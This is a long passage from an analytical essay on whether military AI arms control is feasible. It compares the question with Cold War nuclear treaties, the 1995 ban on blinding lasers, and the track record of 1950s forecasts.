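Long-range missiles are some evidence that waiting can help arms control. An American proposal to freeze their numbers failed in 1964, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. Within a few years the missiles were in silos and easy to recognise. Military AI could in principle also become easier to distinguish from civilian AI, though this is hard to imagine while armed forces buy so much of it from commercial developers.

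### Singling out narrow uses

One reply to the sceptics is that a treaty does not have to limit AI in general. Surgeons, builders and printers use lasers, but in 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China have all joined. An agreement to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons would be similarly narrow. It would affect few systems and no businesses, although nuclear powers are unlikely to let each other inspect their nuclear command systems to check compliance.

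Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, because other states can often see what a weapon does even when they cannot see how it works. However, those states find out about a violation only after the damage is done. With autonomous weapons, even the damage would not show who broke the rule, because a drone strike leaves the same crater whether the drone or its operator chose the target.

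Another possibility is to monitor something physical. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare any AI training run above a set amount of computing and let monitors check it. Such a run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it fairly visible. But monitors could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better AI would help them both catch cheating and spy. A government that feared spying would release less data, which would increase its rival's doubts and lead opponents of the agreement to demand more access.

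Daley thinks equipment that reports only whether a training run complies could slow this cycle, but nobody has shown that it would work against a determined state. The threshold would also go out of date, since models can gain abilities from extra computing after training. The agreement would leave armies free to use the resulting models as they liked. It would work more like a confidence-building measure than a substantive agreement.

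McNamara proposes that one power take a limited step first and invite the others to match it. The AI Frontiers commentary proposes dropping the nuclear model and relying on bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that everyone uses. That might suit commercial AI, but the aviation treaty exempts military aircraft, so a copy of it would not cover military AI.

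### Whether limits would favour China

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, oppose AI arms control even if it is possible. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would decide whether Chinese ones complied. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. Instead, they want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise. They disclose in a note that the AI model Claude largely wrote the middle section, which includes most of the argument about verification.

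Dodge and Hochberg's worry about cheating has a strong precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Their claim about catching up is weaker, because states that are behind often resist limits, as the Soviet Union did over nuclear material in 1957. China now has just over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that this gives it less reason to accept a nuclear cap. A state that is behind gains from a limit if it expects to cheat or if the limit binds only the leader, so the claim about catching up depends heavily on the worry about cheating.

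Dodge and Hochberg's argument also has a problem with enforcement. They write that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, yet they recommend controlling who gets it. Their own examples of evasion include an alleged scheme to smuggle servers through Singapore and Chinese organisations renting restricted chips over the internet. If such evasion would defeat a treaty, it would also weaken an embargo. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that an embargo still slows China down even if some computing power gets through, while a poorly enforced treaty restrains only the side that obeys it. But they cite estimates that the American advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. On those figures, waiting until the mid-2030s would leave the United States with less to lose from a mutual limit.

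Even if Dodge and Hochberg are wrong about who would gain, their advice makes an agreement less likely if enough people in Washington believe it.

### Treaties that lapsed

Even if Washington and Beijing sign an agreement in the 2030s, it may not last. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. It withdrew from the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. The remaining treaty, New START, had limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces since 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

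No agreement has replaced New START. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Putin offered to keep observing the main limits while the two countries worked out a successor, but President Trump declined. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By December, negotiations had not begun.

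On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, which was the only hint of movement. The three countries have had a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, and it has produced no arms control.

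The decline began well before New START expired. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements signed since 1817 and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s, but none in the 2000s. Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 had no oversight.

A treaty that lapses may still have worked for decades. The ABM Treaty lasted almost 30 years, the INF Treaty 31 and New START 15, and at least one of the three was always in force from October 1972 to February 2026. Under the INF Treaty the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Their combined arsenals have fallen to a small fraction of what they were in the mid-1980s, although much of that decline was due to the end of the Cold War. Forecasters should therefore give a lower probability to a military AI limit being in force in 2040 than to one being signed by then.

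The end of New START also complicates the sceptics' explanation. Long-range missiles are among the easiest weapons to verify, and Washington and Moscow had half a century of practice. They still let the limits lapse in 2026, so the obstacle was a lack of political will. That makes an AI agreement less likely in the next few years. Political will can return with a new government or after a bad scare, but software would still be hard to inspect.

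## Whether faster technical change shortens the delay or defeats it

Some people expect the rapid development of AI to shorten the delay in arms control, because governments will see the danger sooner, are already familiar with hotlines, inspections and satellite monitoring, and may be able to use AI to help verify compliance. Others expect it to defeat arms control, because engineers will have replaced the weapons by the time diplomats finish writing rules for them. By then, they argue, armed forces will depend on the new weapons, so if governments don't agree before deployment, they may not agree at all.

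### How far AI moves during a negotiation

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It gives them many tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

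The table applies that rate to diplomatic timescales. The calculations are this reference's, not METR's. The last column uses a longer doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) gave for 2019 to 2025.

| Period | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in the time horizon | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years (the mandate of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons) | 6.7 | about 100 times | about 11 times |
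| Nine years (first proposal to ban blinding lasers to the treaty) | 30 | about 1 billion times | about 44,000 times |
| 17 years (Baruch Plan to the test ban) | 57 | about 100,000 trillion times | about 590 million times |

The two-year figure is a plausible projection. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, so a hundredfold increase would bring them to tasks that take one person well over a year of full-time work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never moved by as much as 10 per cent, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. A 10 per cent error in the doubling time would put the two-year growth between 67 and 170 times.

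The 17-year figure is not a forecast. Fifty-seven doublings from 27 hours would give a model that completes tasks needing 350 trillion years of human work, and a shortage of chips, electricity or money would presumably end the trend long before then. The rate is not steady either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. A forecaster can conclude from the 57 doublings only that nobody knows what a military AI treaty signed in 2043 would have to cover.

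Even over two years, a measure based on software tasks is only a proxy for military capability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise suggests that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Much military work is also hard to check. A targeting system, for example, has to judge whether the people beside a vehicle are soldiers while an enemy tries to mislead it, and nobody may ever learn whether it was right. Armed forces also need sensors, munitions and trained crews, whose numbers do not double every few months. The time horizon is therefore probably a poor guide to drones, though a fair one to cyber operations.

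### Nuclear weapons changed quickly too

Nuclear negotiators also had to deal with fast-changing technology. The first hydrogen bomb, which the United States exploded in November 1952, released about ten megatons, roughly 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. This means the largest explosion available had doubled about every nine months since 1945. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach its target in about half an hour, compared with many hours for a bomber. A treaty written in 1950 for aircraft carrying fission bombs would have been badly out of date before the decade ended.

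The growth in yield did not continue. If it had continued at the same rate, the biggest bomb in August 1963 would have released about 170,000 megatons. The largest ever tested, a Soviet device in October 1961, released about 50 megatons and never became a regular weapon. Bigger explosions had stopped being useful, so designers worked on smaller warheads and more accurate missiles. Similarly, an AI capability could keep growing after armies have stopped gaining much from it.

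Rapid technical change did not prevent the test ban of 1963, but it did not obviously speed it up either. The two powers signed almost eleven years after the first hydrogen bomb and six years after the first intercontinental missile. The treaty forbids every nuclear explosion in the places it covers, so it applies there to tests of any new type of warhead. SALT I, by contrast, limited particular kinds of equipment, which changed during the negotiations.

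### Multiple warheads and SALT I

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. The United States began flight tests in August 1968, fifteen months before SALT opened, and deployed its first such missiles in 1970. That April, the American delegation offered to ban MIRV testing and deployment on condition of on-site inspection, which Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which it needed to catch up. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger did not want a complete ban, and *Nixon and Arms Control* records that they had rejected one by the end of 1970.

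*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* describes their decision as a gamble. The Vietnam War had left the United States too short of money for a larger arms race, and they hoped that better technology would restore its nuclear superiority. They misjudged how fast the Soviet programme would move. The Soviets began flight tests in 1973, on missiles that could carry more and heavier warheads than the American ones. According to an official Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred of these missiles could have destroyed the most accurate American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. The two countries added about 12,000 warheads in the decade after SALT I, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*.

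In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) calls this the closest he came to second-guessing his record. A harsher article on the same site (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) says that he and every other important participant knew full well what would follow.

If they did know, SALT I failed on this point because Washington expected to stay ahead, not because technology had outrun the diplomats' understanding. Rapid technical change still made a ban harder to verify. Each side could watch the other's flight tests from a distance, so both could have checked a test ban agreed before August 1968. After the tests had succeeded, satellites could not show how many warheads sat under a missile's nose cone. The best moment to agree had therefore passed before the United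 States deployed any missiles with multiple warheads. A new AI capability can also reach the stage where a ban is harder to verify, without anything as visible as a missile test.

### What negotiators might gain from speed

There is some evidence that fast progress makes people see danger sooner. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how Anthropic began urging its rivals to accept a form of AI arms control after rapid advances in its own models. But this warning comes from a company and concerns the most advanced models in general. A defence ministry could look at the same advances and conclude that it must not come second.

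Experience should save more time, because today's negotiators can copy old agreements, whereas Baruch and Gromyko were arguing about institutions that nobody had ever built. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre suggest an agreement on accidents between autonomous ships, modelled on the 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet warships kept clear of each other. Governments could probably write such an agreement in months. Old agreements are less helpful when their methods of checking compliance do not work. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could show inspectors a compliant weapon and then update its software after they left, which is far quicker than building another missile.

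AI may eventually help check compliance. Shaw and colleagues expect it to detect changes at sensitive sites in satellite images, find patterns in orders for equipment and biological materials, and build simulations of a plant so that inspectors arrive with better questions. Most of this would help enforce existing nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, but it would do much less to show what a drone's software is doing.

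Faster technical change also adds to the fear of spying. Daley notes that a government handing over monitoring data has to consider what its rival's future models could extract from the stored records, as well as what present ones can. In his own example of successful preparation, an international group of scientists spent two decades working out how to verify a complete nuclear test ban before governments adopted one. Daley thinks that is too long for AI, and recommends short rounds of joint testing that might begin unofficially. Monitors would also have to work faster than their nuclear predecessors, because a warning would be useless if they discovered a forbidden training run only after someone had copied the finished model.

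### Agreeing before deployment

If restraint gets harder once a weapon is in service, governments could try to start earlier. Shaw and colleagues call this anticipatory arms control, meaning restraint before a technology arrives in forms that are already military or difficult to restrict. They argue in their July 2026 proposal that there is much less room for restraint once a company releases a capability or nuclear planners adopt it. AI laboratories therefore get a role that Cold War arms control mostly reserved for states, because they decide what a model can do, or who may use it, before any government has a weapon to negotiate about. The principles from the Asilomar meeting cover those decisions as well as the duties of states.

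Several governments and leading AI companies have endorsed the idea of a continuing process. But the principles are not binding and do not specify what a government would give up or how others would know that it had. The proposal would also leave most autonomous weapons to other forums. Existing treaty bodies have been slow to help. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft final document but still failed to agree on it.

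Pre-emptive agreements have worked before. Lamberth and Scharre list several, among them the treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the seabed, and suggest that armed forces give up a weapon more easily when they do not yet rely on it for defence. How little countries had to give up probably mattered at least as much. Neither superpower needed Antarctica for its defence, and the treaty let countries with territorial claims there keep them on paper. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, costs more than one in a silo and is harder to control, so countries that joined the Outer Space Treaty gave up a weapon that missiles had already made unattractive.

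The Outer Space Treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from developing a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. The Soviet Union was testing the missile in 1967, the year of the treaty. The US Secretary of Defense said publicly that this was not a violation, and Soviet forces later deployed the missile.

### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

The protocol on blinding lasers is a better test, because two of the major powers were about to have the weapon. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked on the ban for the International Committee of the Red Cross, recalls that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The committee held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the injuries and the law.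 It had to answer officials who said blinding a soldier was better than killing him.

Public anger about landmines then created an opening for the ban, because it led governments to call a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Sweden pressed until they left room on the agenda for new subjects. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a laser protocol and only the United States openly opposed one.

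That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair in South-East Asia, claiming that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks the two products helped, because officials could no longer treat the problem as distant. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. On 1 September the Pentagon changed sides. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) called this a stunning reversal of a 22-year-old policy. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October, after only four half-day sessions set aside to negotiate it. The army cancelled its rifle laser the same month.

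The ban required little of states. It covers only use and transfer, and armies may still use other lasers to measure distances and mark targets. Ten states wanted to forbid production too. Four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, so the conference dropped the idea. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a party may still develop and stockpile the weapon.

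Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum for diplomats in Geneva, explains that even advanced armies came to see a ban on blinding lasers as good for them. The lasers would have cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so no army could have kept a lead for long. In 2015 the memorandum urged governments to ban autonomous weapons in the same way, with a treaty one or two years after serious talks began. No such treaty exists eleven years later. Autonomous weapons are also cheap to copy, but they are far more useful to an army than blinding lasers.

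The laser case gives some support to both views of speed. Governments acted when the danger was close, as people who expect a shorter delay would predict. But they could finish in six weeks only because lawyers, doctors and diplomats had spent nine years preparing, and because no army yet depended on the weapon. A faster technology leaves less time between when officials take a weapon seriously and when their own forces rely on it. Negotiators who don't start work until officials take the weapon seriously will probably be too late.

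### Rules about technology and rules about use

A treaty goes out of date more quickly if it describes a technology in detail. Before the First World War, governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which the wording technically allowed, as Lamberth and Scharre note. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of poisonous "or other gases" and anything analogous to them. When American forces used new and stronger tear gases in Vietnam forty years later, most governments concluded that the protocol covered them.

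The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two methods. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon and lists particular chemicals that states must declare to inspectors. The nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018 was not on the list. The general ban still covered it, but members did not agree on an addition to the list until November 2019.

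The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) avoids this problem. It bans laser weapons designed to blind and sets no limit on a laser's power or wavelength, so better lasers have not made it obsolete.

Rules about how a weapon is used can fail too. Under the maritime law of 1914, before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard. Germany tried at first to comply, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable to even a lightly armed merchant ship, so the rule had become too dangerous to obey even though its wording still made sense.

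For AI, the clearest case of a rule tied to technology is a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Lamberth and Scharre cite research on image recognition which found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If the same held for the models a treaty covered, a training run just under the limit could achieve what would have taken about 100 times as much computing five years earlier. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each revision would reopen the agreement. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and at METR's current rate the time horizon would grow more than 300-fold in that time.

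A rule could instead cover something physical that software updates do not change. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous. The INF Treaty worked similarly. It banned whole classes of missile, so inspectors did not have to establish which ones carried nuclear warheads. But a ban on all small armed drones would also cover remotely piloted ones that armies already value, so governments are much less likely to accept it than they were to accept the ban on blinding lasers.

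Human authority over nuclear launch is the rule most likely to last. It does not depend on any particular chip, model or algorithm, so it would mean the same thing after 57 doublings. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it in 2024 without settling any technical definitions. Governments can write agreements like this quickly and do not have to keep revising them, so faster technical change should make them more common relative to detailed limits on hardware or computing.

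The rule is very hard to check, and it faces the same pressure as the old submarine law. If missiles arrive faster, or if leaders come to believe that a rival's automated system will act first, waiting for a human decision may start to look dangerous. A government could also keep the rule in form while giving up most of what it protects. For example, a president who has a few minutes to approve a launch, and whose only information about the attack comes from an AI system, still has the final say but has very little basis for refusing.

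## Whether the pessimists of the 1950s were wrong

The many people who despaired of controlling nuclear weapons in the 1950s made several different predictions. Some thought that Washington and Moscow would never agree on arms control, or not until they had settled their wider quarrel. Some thought that nuclear war would follow if the two did not agree. Many also expected the bomb to spread to a dozen countries or more. Several forecasters were right about one of these predictions and wrong about another. The series of agreements that governments later signed therefore does not by itself show that pessimists about military AI will be wrong too.

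In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) collected many of the period's forecasts. He wanted to persuade readers that fear of nuclear weapons has done more harm than good, so he had a reason to pick warnings that now look foolish. He also quotes a colleague's remark that the people interested in the spread of nuclear weapons were those inclined to worry about it. His collection shows how particular forecasts turned out, but not what share of all forecasters were wrong.

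### Whether Washington and Moscow could agree

Hans Morgenthau, an American scholar of international relations, gave the best-known argument against expecting disarmament. In his textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he argued that states arm because they are in conflict, so they will disarm only after settling the conflict. Truman's officials took a similar view in NSC 68, a strategy paper of April 1950, which concluded that the United States could not hope to negotiate effective international control of atomic energy until Soviet policy had changed drastically.

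Under Eisenhower, much of the scepticism came from the departments that built and used the weapons. In Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), Senator Hubert Humphrey complained that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed every move by the State Department to control nuclear weapons. He had tried four times in 1959 to get money from Congress for arms control studies, without success. Jerome Wiesner wrote in the foreword to the same issue that most people "do not quite believe in disarmament", and admitted that history gave them good reason.

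NSC 68 has so far been right about international control, if that means anything like the Baruch Plan. No nuclear power has handed its dangerous plants to an international owner, and no international body has the power to punish a great power for keeping bombs. Sceptics were also right for a long time about the more modest goal of limiting arsenals. Predictions in 1950 and 1960 that the superpowers would not do so that decade were correct, but predictions that they never would had been proved wrong by 1972.

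Morgenthau's claim is harder to judge because he attached it to a condition instead of a date. The superpowers were still rivals when they signed SALT I, so the claim fails if it covers any limit at all, but it does much better if it covers only disarmament. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* concludes that neither side gave up a weapon it really wanted until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Even SALT II, signed in 1979, set ceilings so high that the Soviet Union could have added 1,200 weapons. Deep cuts came with the treaties of 1987 and 1991, as the Cold War was ending. This broadly supports Morgenthau, although the 1987 treaty came almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell, so the cuts were part of the political settlement and did not simply follow it.

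Even people at the centre of the negotiations could not tell when they would reach an agreement. When a reporter asked President Kennedy on 21 March 1963 whether he still had any hope of a test ban, he said his hopes were "somewhat dimmed" (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He explained that the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in principle, but the two sides could not agree on whether there should be seven or three. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than five months later without settling the number.

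### Whether war would follow

Joseph Grew, a senior American diplomat, wrote in 1945 that a future war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world". He gave no date, but his prediction could no longer come true after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Soviet pilots had secretly fought Americans over Korea, but that was surely not the war he had in mind. Albert Einstein thought war was inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations existed. Nobody can yet judge that prediction, because such nations still exist and a war next year would prove him right. The same is true of a 1955 article in the New Zealand Listener. *Living with the Bomb* warned that someone would "sooner or later" set off the final explosion.

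In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, a catastrophic loss of population would return the survivors to barbarism, or a single world government would hold all the major weapons (quoted in full in Mueller 2018, *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*). The century ended with about 190 separate states and none of these outcomes. Russell's exception for the unforeseeable does not make the forecast right, because people were already discussing the possibility that rivals would deter each other for decades.

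The scientist and novelist C. P. Snow is probably the most quoted of these forecasters, and people often quote him unfairly. In December 1960, he told American scientists that nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. Mueller's 2018 article gives the prediction in roughly that form, but his earlier book includes Snow's condition that the nuclear arms race would continue and accelerate. Snow presented this as the alternative to restricting nuclear weapons, starting with a test ban. The superpowers signed a partial test ban in 1963 but continued the race, so it is debatable whether his condition was met. If it was, the forecast was wrong, because no one used a nuclear weapon in the 1960s.

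Herman Kahn's forecast was harder to refute because it was conditional. He firmly believed that unless people thought more seriously about strategy, the world would not reach 2000, and perhaps not even 1965, without a cataclysm. Strategists then did a great deal of thinking, much of it in the *Daedalus* issue to which Kahn contributed. Kahn could claim that this thinking had prevented a cataclysm, and a critic could reply that none had been coming, but the forecast's wording gives no way to decide between them.

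The public was gloomy too, but less consistently. In the spring of 1945 the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans whether they expected the United States to get into another war within 25 years. TIME reported that 36 per cent did, another 23 per cent expected one within 50 years, and only 20 per cent thought the Second World War would be the last. The question did not specify a world war, and American troops were fighting in Korea five years later, so the 36 per cent were right. Later polls did ask about a world war, and according to Mueller large numbers of people expected one within 25 years, but none occurred.

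People who expected war did not necessarily think about it much. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed 6,500 Americans in 1954, and The Harvard Crimson reported that only 8 per cent worried most about war and other world problems. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool wrote in Daedalus that the public had a fairly accurate idea of what hydrogen bombs could do and was still remarkably calm. He gave Eisenhower, who continued to play golf, much of the credit for this calm.

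A few months after the Cuban missile crisis, 52 per cent of respondents told Gallup that their chances of living through an all-out nuclear war would be poor, and 5 per cent thought them very good. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes widespread relief when the test ban came in the summer of 1963. By Mueller's count, American magazines published more than 400 articles a year on nuclear subjects from 1961 to 1963, but only about 120 in 1967. Pollsters largely stopped asking about world war. The Soviet arsenal was growing fast in those years, so public alarm seems to have followed relations between the governments more than the number of weapons.

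### How far the bomb would spread

Forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons are the easiest to check, because they usually gave a number and a year. In 1958, American intelligence agencies thought there might well be 16 nuclear states by 1968. There were five, or six if Israel already had a usable weapon. During the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy said there might be ten, fifteen or twenty by 1964, and there were five.

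Kennedy gave his famous warning in the same answer as his doubts about the test ban. He feared that, "unless we are successful", the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He was explaining why he would keep working for a treaty, but people who repeat the warning tend to drop the condition. China and probably Israel had joined by 1970, making six. India exploded a device in 1974, which made seven at most.

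The warning was based on a Defense Department list of 20 countries that might be able to build the bomb, including Canada, Norway, Switzerland and several Soviet satellites. Mueller finds that only a few of the 20 ever tried and that just three succeeded, namely China, India and Israel. The list therefore left out Pakistan and North Korea, which both have the bomb today. The department could estimate which governments had the engineers and the money, but that was a poor guide to which would want a bomb. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, went further and claimed that no country able to make atomic weapons had resisted the temptation. Most of the countries on the list did resist it, partly because a bomb would have been expensive and alarmed their neighbours.

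Some pessimistic forecasts were accurate. The Spectator recalled in 1954 that scientists in 1945 had expected both halves of the world to own large numbers of bombs within fifteen years. The United States and the Soviet Union each had more than a thousand by 1960. General Groves was too optimistic when he judged the Soviet Union too backward to build a bomb quickly. Snow was half right in predicting that China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but the other nuclear states he expected did not appear.

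China's bomb also led to bad forecasts about what a new nuclear state would do. Kennedy expected China to dominate South-East Asia as soon as it had the bomb. John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, warned that nuclear war would be almost inevitable unless the West greatly strengthened its alliance. Robert Johnson, a much less prominent State Department official, predicted that China would want the bomb mainly to deter an attack, would avoid rash military action, and would be very unlikely to use the bomb first. Mueller judges that Johnson was right on every point.

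### The optimists' record

Advocates of complete disarmament also had a poor record. Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959, argued in *The Arms Race* (1958) that governments could negotiate a comprehensive disarmament treaty. In the same year the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn published a plan to amend the UN Charter and abolish all national armed forces over ten years, leaving a world police force with the only weapons of war. Baratta writes in *The Clark-Sohn Plan* that supporters considered it practical and realistic because Clark and Sohn had drafted it so carefully, but no government began the ten-year process.

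The idea had official support at the highest level. In September 1959 Khrushchev proposed general and complete disarmament to the United Nations, to be completed within four years. In September 1961 the American John McCloy and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin agreed on a statement of principles for it, which covered inspection at every stage and an international peace force. Both countries had resumed nuclear testing only weeks earlier. According to World Beyond War's *World Peace Through Law*, the UN General Assembly passed the statement that December, but governments never put it into effect.

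Kennedy was still hopeful about total disarmament in the spring of 1962. In *The President's News Conference* (1962), he read out a letter to his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, in which he hoped that Rusk would "quickly" be able to report agreement on the outline of a programme. He never got that agreement. A year later he was doubtful about the less ambitious test ban, but he did get it.

It isn't certain how many of these people believed their own proposals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute dismisses the abolition schemes of the 1950s as empty propaganda. Noel-Baker and the two lawyers said only that governments could adopt their plans, not that they probably would. But anyone who expected complete disarmament by the end of the 1960s was much further from the truth than the sceptics, since about 12,000 nuclear warheads still exist.

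Winston Churchill was optimistic for a different reason. In 1955 he suggested that the terror of nuclear war might itself keep the peace. The superpowers never fought a third world war, though Mueller thinks memories of the Second World War would have been enough to prevent one.

### The score

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effective international control until Soviet policy changes (NSC 68, 1950) | No date | No such control even after it changed | Right so far |
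| No limits on arsenals "this decade", said in 1950 or 1960 | 1959 or 1969 | First limits in 1972 | Right |
| No limits on arsenals, ever | No date | First limits in 1972 | Wrong |
| War with the Soviet Union is certain (Grew, 1945) | No date | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 | Wrong |
| Extinction, barbarism or world government (Russell, 1951) | 2000 | None of them | Wrong |
| Bombs go off if the arms race accelerates (Snow, 1960) | 1970 | No use in war | Wrong if the condition was met |
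| Cataclysm without more serious thought (Kahn, about 1960) | 2000, perhaps 1965 | No cataclysm | Cannot be scored |
| Perhaps 16 nuclear states (US intelligence, 1958) | 1968 | Five or six | Far too high |
| Perhaps 10 to 20 nuclear states (Kennedy, 1960) | 1964 | Five | Far too high |
| 15 or 20 nuclear states unless diplomacy succeeds (Kennedy, 1963) | 1975 | Six or seven | Too high, but conditional |
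| Complete disarmament in four years (Khrushchev's proposal, 1959) | 1963 | None | Not achieved |

The pessimists' forecasts were more accurate about arms control than about war. Many expected war because they expected no agreement. The superpowers went 26 years without limiting their arsenals, but they did not fight a nuclear war.

### Whether survival was luck

A forecast can fail because the forecaster was wrong about the danger or because the world was lucky. Dean Acheson thought the United States had merely been lucky in the Cuban missile crisis. In *Reflections on War and Peace, Collective Security, and the Snapping Hounds*, Rusk (1976) agreed about the luck but added that there is such a thing as "planning to be lucky". Smith's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* records that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, remembered wondering during the crisis whether he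 would live to see another Saturday night.

Some of the luck is well documented. On 24 January 1961, four weeks after Snow's speech, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each more than 200 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One of them went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. If that switch had failed, Snow would have seemed right, although the explosion would have been an accident and not an act of war.

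On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Members of the submarine's crew later recalled that the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, talked of firing it until other officers calmed him. Their accounts differ on how close he came. Mueller cites a Soviet source who said the leadership had secretly decided not to go to war even if the United States invaded Cuba. If that is true, a deliberate war was less likely than Americans feared, but the decision would not have restrained a captain who had no contact with Moscow.

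In his 2018 article, Mueller writes that either we are the luckiest people in history or people have overstated the risks. Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, replied in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* that there had been enough near misses to show that the risks were real. Simple arithmetic suggests that there are many possibilities between Mueller's two. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of getting through the 77 years since then would be about 2 per cent, and our survival would indeed be remarkable. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of survival would be 46 per cent, slightly below even odds. At 0.1 per cent, it would be 93 per cent.

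Survival is therefore strong evidence against the view that nuclear war was likely in any given decade. It is much weaker evidence about whether the risk was 1 per cent a year or a tenth of that, a difference that matters a great deal over a century. The near misses help here because they are evidence about the danger that does not depend only on whether war broke out.

The survival of the human race is also weaker evidence against Russell's prediction of extinction than it appears, because nobody would be here to find that he had been right. This point helps Russell more than Snow, since a few nuclear explosions in the 1960s would have left billions of people alive to record them. So would most of the wars that the superpowers could have fought with the arsenals of the early 1950s. The failure of forecasts like Snow's is therefore real evidence that the pessimists were wrong.

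### Warnings that may have worked

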